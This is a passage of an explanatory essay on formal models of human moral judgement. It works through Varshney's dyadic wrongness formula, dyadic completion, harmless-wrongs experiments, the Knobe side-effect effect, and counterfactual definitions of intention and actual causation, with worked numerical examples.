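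The repair is to label each quantity with the person it belongs to:

A_driver = c/P_driver

A_cyclist = c/P_cyclist

W = k × (A_driver × P_cyclist × H)^α

Typecasting now connects each person's two scores, and the formula for wrongness takes one score from each person. Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

W = k × (c² × H / (P_driver × A_cyclist))^α

The act seems less wrong if the driver looks vulnerable or the cyclist looks like an agent. An experiment could test this prediction by describing the driver as a past victim of abuse, or the cyclist as having a criminal record, without changing the collision.

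The labels also remove one of the loops in the original model. A higher estimate of the driver's intentions now lowers the driver's own vulnerability instead of the cyclist's, so it no longer changes how much the cyclist seems to suffer. Adding the effect from the train experiment would restore the loop with the opposite sign. The cyclist would seem more vulnerable if the driver seemed more intentional, her greater suffering would make the driver seem more intentional still, and the estimates could keep rising.

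### Do adults fit an inverse?

Even with the labels, no single inverse relation between A and P fits everyone. The adult woman in the 2007 survey scored higher than the dead woman on both dimensions, which could not happen if A always fell as P rose.

The survey's ratings mostly point in the opposite direction. The supplement by Gray and colleagues lists each capacity's *loadings*, which are its correlations with the two dimensions. Pain has a loading of 0.89 on experience and 0.41 on agency, while planning has 0.55 and 0.82. Since the dimensions are uncorrelated with each other and cover nearly all the variation, the correlation between pain and planning across the thirteen characters is roughly

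(0.89 × 0.55) + (0.41 × 0.82) = 0.83

The characters that seemed better at planning generally also seemed more capable of feeling pain. Even hunger and self-control, which separate the dimensions most clearly, correlate at about 0.3 by the same calculation.

Gray and Wegner acknowledge that adults are usually both agents and patients. They suggest rotating the two axes by 45 degrees, so that, up to a scaling factor, one measures how much mind someone has overall (A + P) and the other measures how far agency exceeds experience (A − P). An adult has a lot of mind, split fairly evenly between agency and experience, and typecasting changes the split. This shows that typecasting is compatible with the survey, but it adds no evidence, because rotating the axes doesn't move any of the characters.

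A modeller could express the same idea by giving each person i a separate constant:

A_i = c_i/P_i

An adult would have a large c_i and a dead woman a small one, and new information would move someone along their own curve. But new information can also change the curve. Khamitov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the more serious the crime, the less rational and less emotionally responsive people thought the criminal was. If A and P both fell, c_i must have fallen too. Unless c_i is fixed in advance, any pair of positive ratings satisfies the equation.

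Perceived agency and patiency may still be inversely related for some groups. White and Schaller found that people gave young children fewer moral rights, and judged their misdeeds more harshly, when the children seemed more cognitively capable. This fits the idea that children who seem more like agents seem less like patients, although judgements about rights don't directly measure perceived suffering.

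### Friends and enemies

Perceived minds also depend on who is looking. Varshney adds two offsets for group membership:

P_in-group = P_baseline + Δ_P

A_out-group = A_baseline + Δ_A

People see members of their own group as more vulnerable than they otherwise would, and members of other groups, especially enemies, as more intentional. Suppose everyone starts with an A and a P of 0.5, both offsets are 0.1, and H is 0.5. If an outsider attacks a member of the observer's group, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18. If a member of the observer's group attacks an outsider, neither offset applies and the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

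Typecasting widens this gap. With c at 0.25, raising the insider's P to 0.6 lowers the insider's A to about 0.42, and raising the outsider's A to 0.6 lowers the outsider's P to about 0.42. The insider's attack on the outsider then has a product of about 0.09, half that of the same attack by the outsider on the insider. Typecasting also means that the offsets aren't independent additions to the model, because changing one of a person's scores changes the other.

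The same device could represent other social categories. *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm* (2024) uses typecasting to explain why people more readily picture men as perpetrators and women as victims. This would mean a positive Δ_A for men and a positive Δ_P for women.

The sign of Δ_A is less certain than Varshney assumes. Khamitov and colleagues contrast typecasting with research on dehumanisation, which suggests that people may deny members of a group their full humanity, partly to reduce guilt about having harmed them. If people see enemies as less rational and self-controlled, and A measures those capacities, Δ_A is negative. The formula would then make an enemy's attack less wrong than a stranger's, even when the observer condemns the enemy more.

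## How missing victims and culprits are filled in

In Varshney's formula, an act with no patient has a wrongness of zero. Yet people condemn many acts that have no obvious victim. Suppose a car kills a man's dog, and he cooks and eats the dog in private. Many people would call this wrong, but under the formula it can be wrong only if someone in the story can suffer.

According to the dyadic theory, observers supply a missing victim themselves, which Schein and Gray (2018) call *dyadic completion* in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*. Observers also supply a culprit when they see suffering without one. After accidents and natural disasters, people blame other individuals, companies or God, and medieval Europeans put pigs on trial. Observers may also see a weak causal link as stronger than it is. In one experiment, people held a driver more responsible for a crash if he was hurrying home to hide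 cocaine than if he had a more innocent reason to hurry.

### Experiments on missing victims

The main evidence that completion is automatic comes from experiments that Gray, Schein and Ward published in 2014. In one, participants rated how immoral various acts were and whether they had victims. Some acts were clearly harmful, such as murder, some were clearly harmless, such as taking the bus, and some broke a taboo without obviously hurting anyone, such as rubbing feces on a Bible. Half the participants had plenty of time and were told to think carefully, while the other half had to answer quickly and intuitively. The hurried group saw more harm. If people invented victims only to justify a verdict afterwards, extra time should have helped them find more.

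Other experiments in the set did not ask about victims. After exposure to acts such as necrophilia and desecrating a Bible, participants judged children in photographs to be suffering more, but not to be more bored. In a related study, people who had just read about flag-burning or sex with a supermarket chicken rated unrelated injuries as more painful. They did not rate Chinese characters as more unpleasant, so a general bad mood probably does not explain the higher pain ratings.

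These results show that taboo acts quickly make people think of harm, but not that they think of harm before they condemn the act. People could condemn the act out of immediate disgust and think of a victim a moment later.

In completion, as Schein and Gray define it, condemning an act leads people to see harm in it, so something else has to start the condemnation. They suggest that people may have learned by rote that the act is wrong, or that the act may resemble harm just enough to trigger a weak moral judgement. In research by Rottman and colleagues, seven-year-olds who heard that some arbitrary acts were "just wrong" went on to link those acts with harm. This is completion, but it is awkward for a theory based on harm because the children seem to have accepted that the acts were wrong before they had any victim in mind. Schein and Gray reply that judgements learned by rote stay intuitive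 only to the extent that people associate the act with harm.

### The completion operator

Varshney writes completion as

C(O) → {A, P}

where O is everything the observer knows about the case. Whatever O contains, the result must include both an agent and a patient. For a missing culprit, he gives an order of search: an individual, then the system or the government, then God, fate or nature. For a missing victim, he suggests society, the environment or the community, in no particular order.

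The notation specifies what goes in and what comes out, but not how to get from one to the other. A program would need a list of candidates and a rule for choosing among them. Suppose an observer gives the man who ate his dog an A of 0.9 and thinks of two possible victims. The man might make himself ill, and children in the street might find out and be distressed. With invented ratings from 0 to 1, and with k and α both set to 1, the formula gives:

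| Candidate victim | Vulnerability (P) | Causality (H) | Wrongness (A × P × H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Children in the street | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.081 |

A program that picks the most vulnerable candidate chooses the children and returns 0.081. Schein and Gray report that completion often makes people think of suffering children, which gives this rule some support. A program that picks the largest product chooses the man and returns 0.18, and one that counts both victims returns 0.261. The same private meal can therefore be more than three times as wrong under one rule as under another. The choice of victim also determines which facts could change the verdict. Proof that the meat was safe would lower the score if the man is the victim, but not if the children are.

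The program also needs a strength for each inferred role, because neither victim has suffered. The children's H of 0.1 could mean that they would probably find out but hardly mind, or that they would be horrified if they found out but probably never will. If the 0.1 already includes the chance of discovery, a program that also discounts imaginary victims for being uncertain would count that chance twice.

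Treating the man as his own victim causes another problem with typecasting. The driver and the cyclist had separate scores, but here the agent and the patient are the same person. If the observer learns that the man has a weak stomach and doubles his P to 0.8, Varshney's inverse rule halves his A to 0.45. The product stays at 0.18, so the man's vulnerability cannot affect how wrong it is for him to endanger himself.

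Varshney's own candidates for the missing victim may not fix the formula either. He argues that corporations cannot feel pain or fear, and concludes that the P of a group is effectively zero. If that also applies to "society", the formula still gives a wrongness of about zero when an observer names society as the victim.

Finally, the program needs a rule for when to leave a role empty. Varshney requires every moral computation to produce a complete dyad, so a falling branch that breaks a cyclist's wrist must have a culprit, perhaps the council that failed to prune the tree. If the program treated a spelling mistake as a moral case, it would have to find a victim too. Schein and Gray suggest a stopping condition: judgements based on harm probably begin only once someone notices a broken norm. But the formula has no variable for norms, and the program can't use wrongness as the trigger because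 W remains zero until the program has found a patient.

### Are there harmless wrongs?

The main rival to the dyadic theory is *moral foundations theory*, developed by Jonathan Haidt and his collaborators. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) describes it as a leading example of the view that the moral mind has several specialised modules. Suffering triggers the harm module, and four others respond to acts that involve fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. On this account, the purity module can lead people to condemn the man who ate his dog whether or not they see a victim. If people later mention his health or the neighbours' children, they may only be defending a verdict they have already reached.

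The best-known evidence for this view is an unpublished study by Haidt and colleagues. Participants read about a brother and sister who have loving, consensual sex and keep it secret. They condemned the siblings even after the experimenter assured them that nobody was harmed, and struggled to explain why. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding*.

Defenders of the dyadic theory reply that the participants didn't believe the assurance. When Royzman and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2015, they asked participants how believable it was that the sex would have no bad consequences. Participants rejected the premise, even when the researchers argued against them in interviews. Schein and Gray argue that the original experimenters had forbidden participants to give their real reason by ruling out harm as an answer.

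Schein and Gray also cite an earlier survey of adults in Philadelphia and Brazil, in which 64% thought that consensual incest deserved punishment and 59% identified victims. They see these figures as closely matched, as their theory predicts. But similar totals don't show that the same people gave both answers. If both figures describe the same respondents, between 5% and 41% of them wanted to punish the siblings without identifying a victim.

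How much this matters depends on how strong the theory's claim is. In 2018, Schein and Gray called it a statistical relation and allowed for rare exceptions that people could maintain only with effort. By 2025, Gray and Pratt had written that "harmless wrongs do not exist", in a passage quoted by the blog Exploring the Problem Space. Varshney's formula needs the stronger claim because it makes W zero whenever P is zero. One person who condemns the siblings but sincerely sees no victim would contradict the formula, but would only be an exception to a statistical trend.

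Defenders of the dyadic theory can point to strong correlations between perceived harm and condemnation. In one study, perceived harm correlated at 0.70 with condemnation of impure acts such as selling one's soul. In another, it explained 30 times as much of the variation in moral opposition to genetically modified food as disgust did. In *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, Schein, Ritter and Gray report three studies in which perceived harm accounted for much, and in many cases all, of the link between disgust and condemnation. The theory predicts these correlations, but they could also arise if people condemn first and perceive harm afterwards.

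### Small and large impurities

Pluralists, who think that moral judgement has more than one basis, have looked for signs that people judge impurity and harm by different rules. Rottman and Young proposed that a mere trace of impurity is enough for condemnation, while the wrongness of a harmful act depends on its severity. Adetula, Forscher and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation of Harm and Purity Transgressions in Africans*, tested this with 783 people in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Tanzania. They used 16 harmful acts and 16 impure ones, each in a mild and a severe version. Someone throws a small or a large rock at a farm animal, for example, or eats a small or a large amount of flesh from a corpse. Participants rated each act from 0 to 100, with these averages:

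| Kind of act | Wrongness, mild | Wrongness, severe | Harmfulness, mild | Harmfulness, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 79.25 | 84.78 | 76.46 | 83.89 |
| Impure | 86.62 | 87.45 | 77.79 | 79.53 |

Severity added 5.5 points to the wrongness of harmful acts but only 0.8 points to the wrongness of impure acts. This supports Rottman and Young, although the difference between the two kinds of act was smaller than in their American samples. More than a third of the remaining respondents had failed or skipped an attention check, but the results were consistent when they were included.

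The dyadic theory may explain part of this pattern, because severity raised rated harmfulness by 7.4 points for harmful acts but only 1.7 for impure ones. If eating more of a corpse hardly seems more harmful, the theory predicts that it will hardly seem more wrong.

The theory fits less well when the two rows are compared. People saw the severe impure acts as less harmful than the severe harmful acts, yet rated them as slightly more wrong. In the verbal theory, broken norms or disgust could explain the difference, while Varshney would have to put it into k. The evidence for an overall difference in wrongness is weak, however, because the ratings varied widely between scenarios. Some of the impure acts also have plain victims, such as a colleague whose drink contains urine, so the comparison did not test only harmless wrongs.

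Another defence of the dyadic theory is that scenarios about purity are weird, and that weirdness distorts people's judgements. *Disentangling Weirdness from Moral Purity* (Boots, 2025), a master's paper, tested this by comparing impure acts with both ordinary and weird harmful acts. Magnitude affected judgements of both kinds of harmful act, but not of impure ones. Boots takes this as evidence for separate psychological mechanisms. The result makes weirdness a poor explanation, but a single mechanism could still produce the pattern if larger impurities don't seem more harmful, as the African ratings suggest.

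### Harms that nobody condemns

Finding a victim may not be enough to make an act seem wrong. Royzman and Borislow argued in 2022 that, for every condition psychologists had proposed for condemning harmful acts, some harmful acts meet the condition but people don't think them immoral. The boxer's knockout is an act of this kind.

Kürthy and Sousa (2024), in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*, replied to Royzman and Borislow with two studies. The first added a measure of perceived injustice to Royzman and Borislow's design, and the second manipulated injustice. They concluded that injustice connects harm to condemnation. Royzman and Borislow answered that the same findings fit their own account, in which moral judgement draws on remembered examples.

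If Kürthy and Sousa are right, a program has to do more than fill in the missing victim or culprit. It might correctly infer that a rejected job applicant will suffer, but that would be no reason to judge the employer's choice wrong unless the choice was unfair.

### Avoiding a circular argument

Schein and Gray argue that moral foundations theory is circular because it attributes disagreements about sex education to differences in how much people value purity, but defines purity as moral concern about sex and religion. The dyadic theory risks similar circularity. If researchers explain condemnation by perceived harm, and then treat condemnation as proof that people must have perceived harm, no result could count against the theory.

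Researchers can measure perceived harm separately from moral judgement. One group could rate how much suffering taboo acts cause, without being asked about morality, while another judges how wrong the acts are. The harm ratings must also measure more than dislike. *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment* (Gray, MacCormack and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes perceived harm from both bodily arousal and appraisals such as how disgusting something is. Separate measurement still can't establish whether perceived harm or moral judgement comes first, because people may privately condemn an act while rating the suffering it causes.

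An experiment can provide better evidence by changing the harm directly, which causal models call an intervention. Hester and colleagues used sentences with a meaningless verb, such as "John gished Mary". Participants read them under time pressure and condemned John more when he gished Mary intentionally rather than accidentally, and when she cried rather than laughed. Because the verb was made up, participants could not have already learned whether gishing was wrong.

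Perceived harm can cause condemnation, but the harmless-wrongs dispute is about whether people can condemn without it. An experiment to test this would remove perceived harm and leave the taboo in place. Haidt and colleagues tried to do this with the story of the two siblings, but Royzman's interviews suggest that an experimenter's assurance is not enough to remove perceived harm. Researchers could instead look for people who sincerely accept that an act harmed nobody, using a threshold for "no harm" set before anyone gives a moral verdict. If those people still consistently condemned the act, a formula that multiplies by P would be wrong about them.

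## Inferring intention from what happened

Hester's participants learned from the sentence whether John had gished Mary on purpose. Outside an experiment, an observer usually sees only an act and its consequences, and has to infer the intention from them. In Varshney's version of the dyadic theory, people see more intention behind an act when its outcome is bad than when it is good. His evidence is the *side-effect effect*, also called the Knobe effect.

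### The chairman and the environment

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman. Each person read one of two stories. In both, the vice-president proposes a programme that will increase profits, and the chairman approves it because he wants to make as much money as he can. In the first story, the vice-president adds that the programme will harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about that, and the programme does harm the environment. The second story is identical except that "help" replaces "harm".

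A second pair of stories, read by 42 people, was about a lieutenant who sends his squad up a hill and cares only about capturing it. In one story his order moves the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, and in the other it moves them out of it. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave a German version of the chairman's story to a random sample of the German population.

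| Story and sample | Said he did the harm intentionally | Said he gave the help intentionally |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman, 78 people in Manhattan | 82% | 23% |
| Lieutenant, 42 people in Manhattan | 77% | 30% |
| Chairman, 2,295 people in Germany | 90.5% | 7.5% |

In Knobe's experiments, people gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad, but only 1.4 for praise when it was good.

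The German gap is wider than the gap in nearly all earlier studies. Its size varied with respondents' gender, migration background and whether they had a managerial job, but not with their personality traits. In two replications reported in *Valence of agents and recipients moderates the side-effect effect* (2021), the effect depended on whether the agent and the recipient were themselves good or bad. Rasouli Manesh, in *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* ("Measuring the replicability of the Knobe effect"), reports a pattern contrary to Knobe's among 416 Iranian university students, though with only 26 students for each of 16 scenarios.

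One explanation is that people don't quite mean it when they say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. They say it to blame him, because denying it might seem to excuse him. Lindauer and Southwood tested this in 2021 by asking people whether they agreed that the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally, but did so knowingly and deserved blame. People agreed with this about as much as others agreed that the chairman in the second story hadn't helped intentionally.

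That statement makes several claims, and someone might accept it just to express blame. In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler therefore asked 67 people to rank all four combinations of intentional or not and blameworthy or not. This let them blame the chairman without calling the harm intentional, but 52% ranked "intentional and blameworthy" first and only 21% ranked "not intentional but blameworthy" first. In a second study, with 250 people, the ratings barely changed when people saw only one statement instead of all four. Most people do seem to think the harm was intentional.

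Other explanations accept the answers at face value and disagree about what produces them. *A simple definition of 'intentionally'* (Quillien and German, 2021) reviews several. Machery found that people say a customer intentionally pays an extra dollar for an extra-large drink, although paying more was not his aim. He concluded that people count a side effect as intentional when it is a drawback that someone accepts in return for a benefit, whether or not morality is involved. Nichols and Ulatowski suggest that "intentionally" sometimes means "with that motive" and sometimes "knowing that it would happen". Knobe later proposed that people call an effect intentional when the agent's attitude towards it passes some threshold, and that moral considerations move the threshold. On that view, the chairman is indifferent in both stories, and his indifference is enough to make the harm intentional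 but not the help.

Varshney treats the outcome as raising A in his formula, which makes the act more wrong. On the threshold account, the outcome only moves the threshold for using a word, so A and W don't change.

### Reasoning from effect to cause

Varshney also writes the inference as an instance of Bayes' rule:

Pr(A | S, H) ∝ Pr(S | A, H) × Pr(A)

The vertical bar means "given". Pr(A) is the probability that the observer assigned to the intention beforehand, and the left-hand side is the probability after the observer has learned of the suffering and the harm. Suppose a driver passes close to a cyclist with whom he has just been arguing, and she ends up hurt. Treat A as a yes-or-no matter, with a prior probability of 0.3 that he meant to hurt her. Suppose also that she had a 0.9 chance of being hurt if he meant it, and a 0.2 chance if he didn't. The two possibilities then have these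 weights:

meant it: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

didn't mean it: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

Dividing 0.27 by the total of 0.41 gives 0.66, so her injury has more than doubled the probability that he meant to hurt her.

The calculation depends on the gap between 0.9 and 0.2. Varshney's structural equations don't allow this gap because they don't connect intention to suffering. Once H is known, the chance of suffering must be the same whatever the driver intended. If it is 0.9 in both cases, the weights are 0.27 and 0.63, and the probability of intention is 0.27/0.90, or 0.3 again. Any other shared value also gives 0.3, so the observer learns nothing about the driver's intention from the cyclist's injury.

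Adding the missing arrow from intention to harm restores the inference, although the equation needs a small change as well. If intention affects suffering only by way of the harm, an observer who already knows the harm learns nothing more about intention from the suffering. The useful evidence is H:

Pr(A | H) ∝ Pr(H | A) × Pr(A)

An observer who knows only that the cyclist is suffering can still infer the harm, and from the harm the intention, just as a doctor can infer an infection from a fever without supposing that fevers cause infections. Varshney adds an arrow from suffering to intention and concludes that his model is no longer causal, but the inference does not require that arrow.

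Bayes' rule alone doesn't explain why observers should treat good and bad outcomes differently. With the same three numbers, an observer who sees the environment benefit would raise the probability that the chairman meant to help it from 0.3 to 0.66. The outcome in the chairman's story is also little evidence of his intention. Everyone knows in advance what the programme will do, and he would start it for the profits alone, so the environmental outcome is equally likely whether he wants it or not.

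The chairman's decision might be more informative than the outcome if he hadn't already said, in both of the experiment's stories, that he doesn't care about the environment. Suppose half of all chairmen care enough about the environment to turn down a harmful programme. A chairman who approves one must then belong to the other half. Both halves would approve a helpful programme, so approving it wouldn't show which half he belongs to.

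Varshney's unspecified function g represents the asymmetry but doesn't explain it. His counterfactual test also fits the chairman case badly. The chairman would have started the programme even without any intention towards the environment, so under the test, the harm counts as a tragedy and the observer looks for another culprit. Varshney says that asking people to assume A = 0 doesn't override the effect, but then his second step doesn't describe what people do in the case he uses to support his first.

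### A counterfactual definition of intention

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner use a different counterfactual. Roughly, if an agent would not have acted had the act made no difference to an outcome, the agent intends that outcome. They assume that agents choose the act with the highest expected utility for them.

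To apply the definition, a modeller fixes an outcome at the value the act would give it, then lets the agent do something else. If the alternative is now at least as good as the act, the agent acted in order to affect that outcome. In the trolley problem, suppose the agent counts each death as −1 and the effort of pulling the lever as −0.1. Pulling the lever gives −1.1, because one man dies, and leaving it alone gives −5, so the agent pulls it.

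One way to test whether the agent intended the man's death is to hold it fixed, so that he dies whatever the agent does. If the agent then leaves the lever alone, all six people die, for a utility of −6. Pulling the lever is still better, so the death was a side effect. If the survival of the five is held fixed instead, leaving the lever alone gives 0 and the agent no longer has a reason to pull it, so saving the five was the aim.

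The *loop* case is harder. Here the side track rejoins the main line before it reaches the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use one variable for the trolley hitting him and another for his death. The hit causes both the death and the stop, which leads to these results:

| Case | Held fixed | Utility of leaving the lever alone | Utility of pulling it | Does the agent intend it? |
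|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The five live | 0 | −1.1 | Yes |
| Switch | The man dies | −6 | −1.1 | No |
| Loop | The trolley hits the man | −1 | −1.1 | Yes |
| Loop | The man dies | −6 | −1.1 | No |
| Loop, with hit and death as one variable | The man dies | −1 | −1.1 | Yes |

People typically find it less permissible to pull the lever in the loop case than in the ordinary one, although the same number of people live and die. Under the definition, the agent intends to hit somebody only in the loop case, which may explain the difference.

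In the last row, the modeller merges the hit and the death into one variable, so the agent counts as intending to kill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the merged variable is appropriate when someone can't imagine hitting the man without killing him, and they accept that intention depends on the choice of variables. If a program extracts the variables from a story, the way it divides up the events could therefore alone determine whether the agent counts as intending to kill.

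One of the full definition's further conditions covers agents who have two sufficient reasons to act. Suppose the man on the ordinary side track is about to blow up ten other people, so that pulling the lever kills him but saves fifteen others. Holding only his death fixed gives −6 for leaving the lever alone, and holding only the survival of the five fixed gives −10. Both are worse than the −1.1 for pulling it, so by the simple test the agent intends neither outcome. Holding both fixed gives −1, which is better than pulling it. Under the full definition, the agent intends every outcome in the smallest set that, when held fixed, removes the reason to act. Here the agent intends both to kill the man and to save the five.

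Another condition, for gambles that fail, is that a result counts as intended only if it is the best one the agent thinks possible. A surgeon who performs a risky operation acts to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if the operation fails.

The modeller also has to choose which alternatives to compare with the act. In one of the paper's examples, a man can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or do nothing. He values each life at 10, the loss of his shoes at −10.5 and the effort of a rescue at −1. He saves George, because that gives 9 and saving the other two gives 8.5. If the alternative is doing nothing, he intends only to save George. If the alternative is saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to spare his shoes, because he would have saved Tom and Jim if the shoes had been safe either way. One suggestion in the paper is to include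 the socially approved option among the alternatives, which lets a moral norm affect what an agent counts as intending.

Even that doesn't help with the chairman. Suppose the profits are worth 10 to him and the environment is worth nothing. If the environmental harm happens regardless, he still prefers the programme, by 10 to 0. If the profits arrive regardless, he has no reason to start it. He therefore intends the profits and not the harm, and the same calculation applies when the programme helps the environment. No choice of alternatives changes this, because the environment never affects his utility. The definition gives "not intended" in both stories, but about nine in ten Germans say he intended the harm.

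They may be answering a different question, however. Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary (2021) contrast two views of intentional action that the philosopher Michael Bratman described. On the Simple View, a person does something intentionally only if they intend to do that very thing. On the Single Phenomenon View, they must intend something, but it can be something else. If the Single Phenomenon View is right, the chairman can harm the environment intentionally while intending only to make money. The definition could then be correct about "intends" without covering "intentionally".

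Anyone who used the definition to supply A in the dyadic formula would still have a problem, because the chairman's A would be 0, and so would the wrongness of what he did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this problem by defining blameworthiness separately, without requiring intention.

### From intention to permissibility

The definition assumes that the agent's utilities are known. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, had earlier modelled an observer who has to infer them. Their model uses an *influence diagram*, a causal diagram with added nodes for the agent's decisions and for the utility of each result. The modeller finds the plan with the highest expected utility and the best outcome the agent can foresee from it. To find which parts of that outcome the agent intended, the modeller deletes nodes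 and checks whether the best plan changes. Without the five people on the main track, the agent would leave the switch alone, so the agent intended to save them. Deleting the man on the side track does not change the best plan, so the agent did not intend his death.

Looking at whole plans matters when one act makes sense only because of the next. In a case the researchers call the *side-side track*, one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch can send the trolley from the side track to an empty one. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley toward the five people. The model includes the second switch in the intention, so the plan saves everyone. The researchers therefore expected people to find the first throw permissible, but left the experiment for later.

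The observer's guesswork proceeds by trial and error:

1. Draw a possible set of desires and norms for the agent. Most simulated agents want people to live, a few want them dead, and some value a brother far more than a stranger.
2. Work out what an agent like that would do.
3. Keep the draw if the result matches what the real agent did, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat many times, and count how many of the remaining agents intended harm.

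This method also uses Bayes' rule, but the likelihoods come from a theory of how people make decisions. Few innocent motives would lead an agent to divert the trolley from one stranger towards two, so that choice rules out most of the well-meaning simulated agents. If the one person is the agent's brother, many of them remain plausible.

The final step turns the inferred intention into a verdict:

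permissibility = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × lives score

The intention score falls as harmful intent becomes more probable, and the lives score rises with the number of lives saved minus the number lost. Both follow S-shaped curves between 0 and 1. For an act that saves five people and kills one, with a 0.1 probability of harmful intent, the paper's curves give an intention score of 0.80, a lives score of 0.77 and a permissibility of 0.80. If the probability of harmful intent is 0.5, the intention score drops to 0.20 and permissibility to 0.31, although the outcome is the same. Permissibility is the probability that an observer will call the act permissible, which suits a judgement that most people treat as yes or no.

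The researchers tested the model on 100 people recruited online, who read about a man named Hank throwing the switch in 11 versions of the trolley problem. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it to kill those on the side track, whether he did it to save those on the main track, and what he probably believed about the value of loved ones. They found the act more permissible when it saved more lives, and less so when it killed the brother. They saw an intention to kill mostly when Hank saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother.

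The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, and a version with only three of its five main parameters reached 0.95. This very close fit covers a narrow set of cases, because all 11 versions of the dilemma used the ordinary side track, where nobody's death is a means to anything. The experiment therefore tests how well the model infers what Hank wanted, but hardly tests its distinction between means and side effects. For the loop case, the researchers relied on the direction of earlier published findings.

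The wording of the questions may also have helped. People who say the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally" might well deny that he started the programme *in order to* harm it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked only about "in order to", which is much closer than "intentionally" to what their model computes.

### Intention in movement

Readers of a trolley story are told where the tracks go and what the agent knows, but a witness at the roadside has to judge these things from how a car and a bicycle move. In *Moral Dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues model such judgements based on people's intuitive grasp of physics, psychology and causality. Their model infers to what extent an agent wanted and intended to cause or prevent harm. They report that it reproduces the general pattern of earlier findings and makes numerical predictions for new scenarios in which one agent harms or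 helps another.

Models of this kind need to work out what would have happened otherwise. Gerstenberg et al., in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment*, focus on collisions, where people can imagine the alternative using their sense of how objects move. For example, a witness could imagine the car continuing straight on. If it would have passed the cyclist with a metre to spare, and the driver had to turn sharply to reach her, few innocent aims explain the turn. A simulation like this could also replace the invented 0.9 and 0.2 in the Bayesian calculation with estimates of how often a careless driver and a malicious one would hit her.

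### Attitudes as causes

Quillien and German propose an account that can explain the chairman case. In their account, people call an outcome intentional to the extent that it was caused by how much the agent wanted it to happen, or not to happen. That attitude must also cause the outcome in the usual way, through the agent's decision. They imagine a king whose advisers learn from a brain sensor that he would like a bridge, and build one without asking him. His desire caused the bridge, but he didn't build it intentionally.

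Suppose the chairman starts a programme whenever the value of its profits, 10, plus his attitude to its side effect is greater than 0. His actual attitude is 0, so he goes ahead in both the harm and help stories. Now replace his indifference with the attitude people might expect of a decent person, which could be −20 for harm and +20 for help. The programme then stops in the harm story but still goes ahead in the help story, so only the harm depended on his indifference.

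Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner keep the chairman's attitude fixed and imagine that his act has no effect on the environment. Quillien and German instead change the attitude and see whether the effect still occurs, so their definition can distinguish two stories that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's cannot.

The result depends on which attitude the observer imagines. The asymmetry disappears if the observer imagines a chairman who hated helping the environment, at −20, because he would have rejected the helpful programme too. *Supplementary Information for “A simple definition of ‘Intentionally’”* describes models of causal judgement in which people mostly imagine normal alternatives, and few people would imagine such a chairman. On this account, a norm affects the verdict by making some alternatives easier to imagine, without a separate rule for bad outcomes. If this is right, judgements of causation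 should show the same asymmetry as judgements of intention, and they did in one of Quillien and German's six studies.

People don't say that a novice who hits a difficult target by pure luck did so intentionally, although the novice wanted to hit it as much as any expert. Quillien's *Luck and Intentional Action* proposes that chance weakens the causal link between the desire and the outcome, so people judge the desire to be a weak cause and give a low rating for intention.

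A formula that multiplies A by H counts causality twice if people's ratings of intentionality already reflect how strongly the agent caused the outcome. When α is 1, a lucky shot that halved both ratings would cut the wrongness to a quarter of its value.

A program could avoid the problem by taking the parts of an intentional action as separate inputs. Cushman (2015), in *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality*, describes intentional action as a causal chain in which beliefs and desires produce a plan, the plan produces an act, and the act produces an outcome. Different judgements depend on different links. A man who has wished his elderly neighbour dead for years has a bad character, but he has done nothing wrong. The chairman has no desire to harm the environment but firmly believes that he will. In Cushman's 2008 experiments, belief mattered more than desire to judgements of wrongness,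 so a formula with an input for each could classify the chairman's act as wrong without first settling whether he acted intentionally.

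## Causal responsibility and blame shared among many

The chairman did not act alone. A vice-president proposed the programme, and other people presumably carried it out. To judge any of them, an observer needs to know who caused the damage and how much responsibility each person bears.

Lawyers often use the *but-for* test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. This test gives the wrong result when a driver on the phone hits a cyclist and the car's brakes had also failed. Either the phone or the brake failure alone would have led to the collision, so neither counts as a cause, and the cyclist's injury has no cause under the test.

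### Two stone-throwers

Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, discusses a harder case. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters it. Suzy plainly broke the bottle, but Billy's stone would have broken it if she hadn't thrown hers.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual causation* for such cases. It lets the modeller change some of the surrounding circumstances before applying the but-for test. An act caused an outcome if:

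1. Both of them happened.
2. With some other variables set to suitable values, the outcome disappears without the act and returns with it. The outcome must also return if the modeller undoes some of those changes, or puts variables between the act and the outcome back to the values they really had.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. If dropping a match caused a fire, "dropping a match and sneezing" did not.

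The stone-throwers need these equations:

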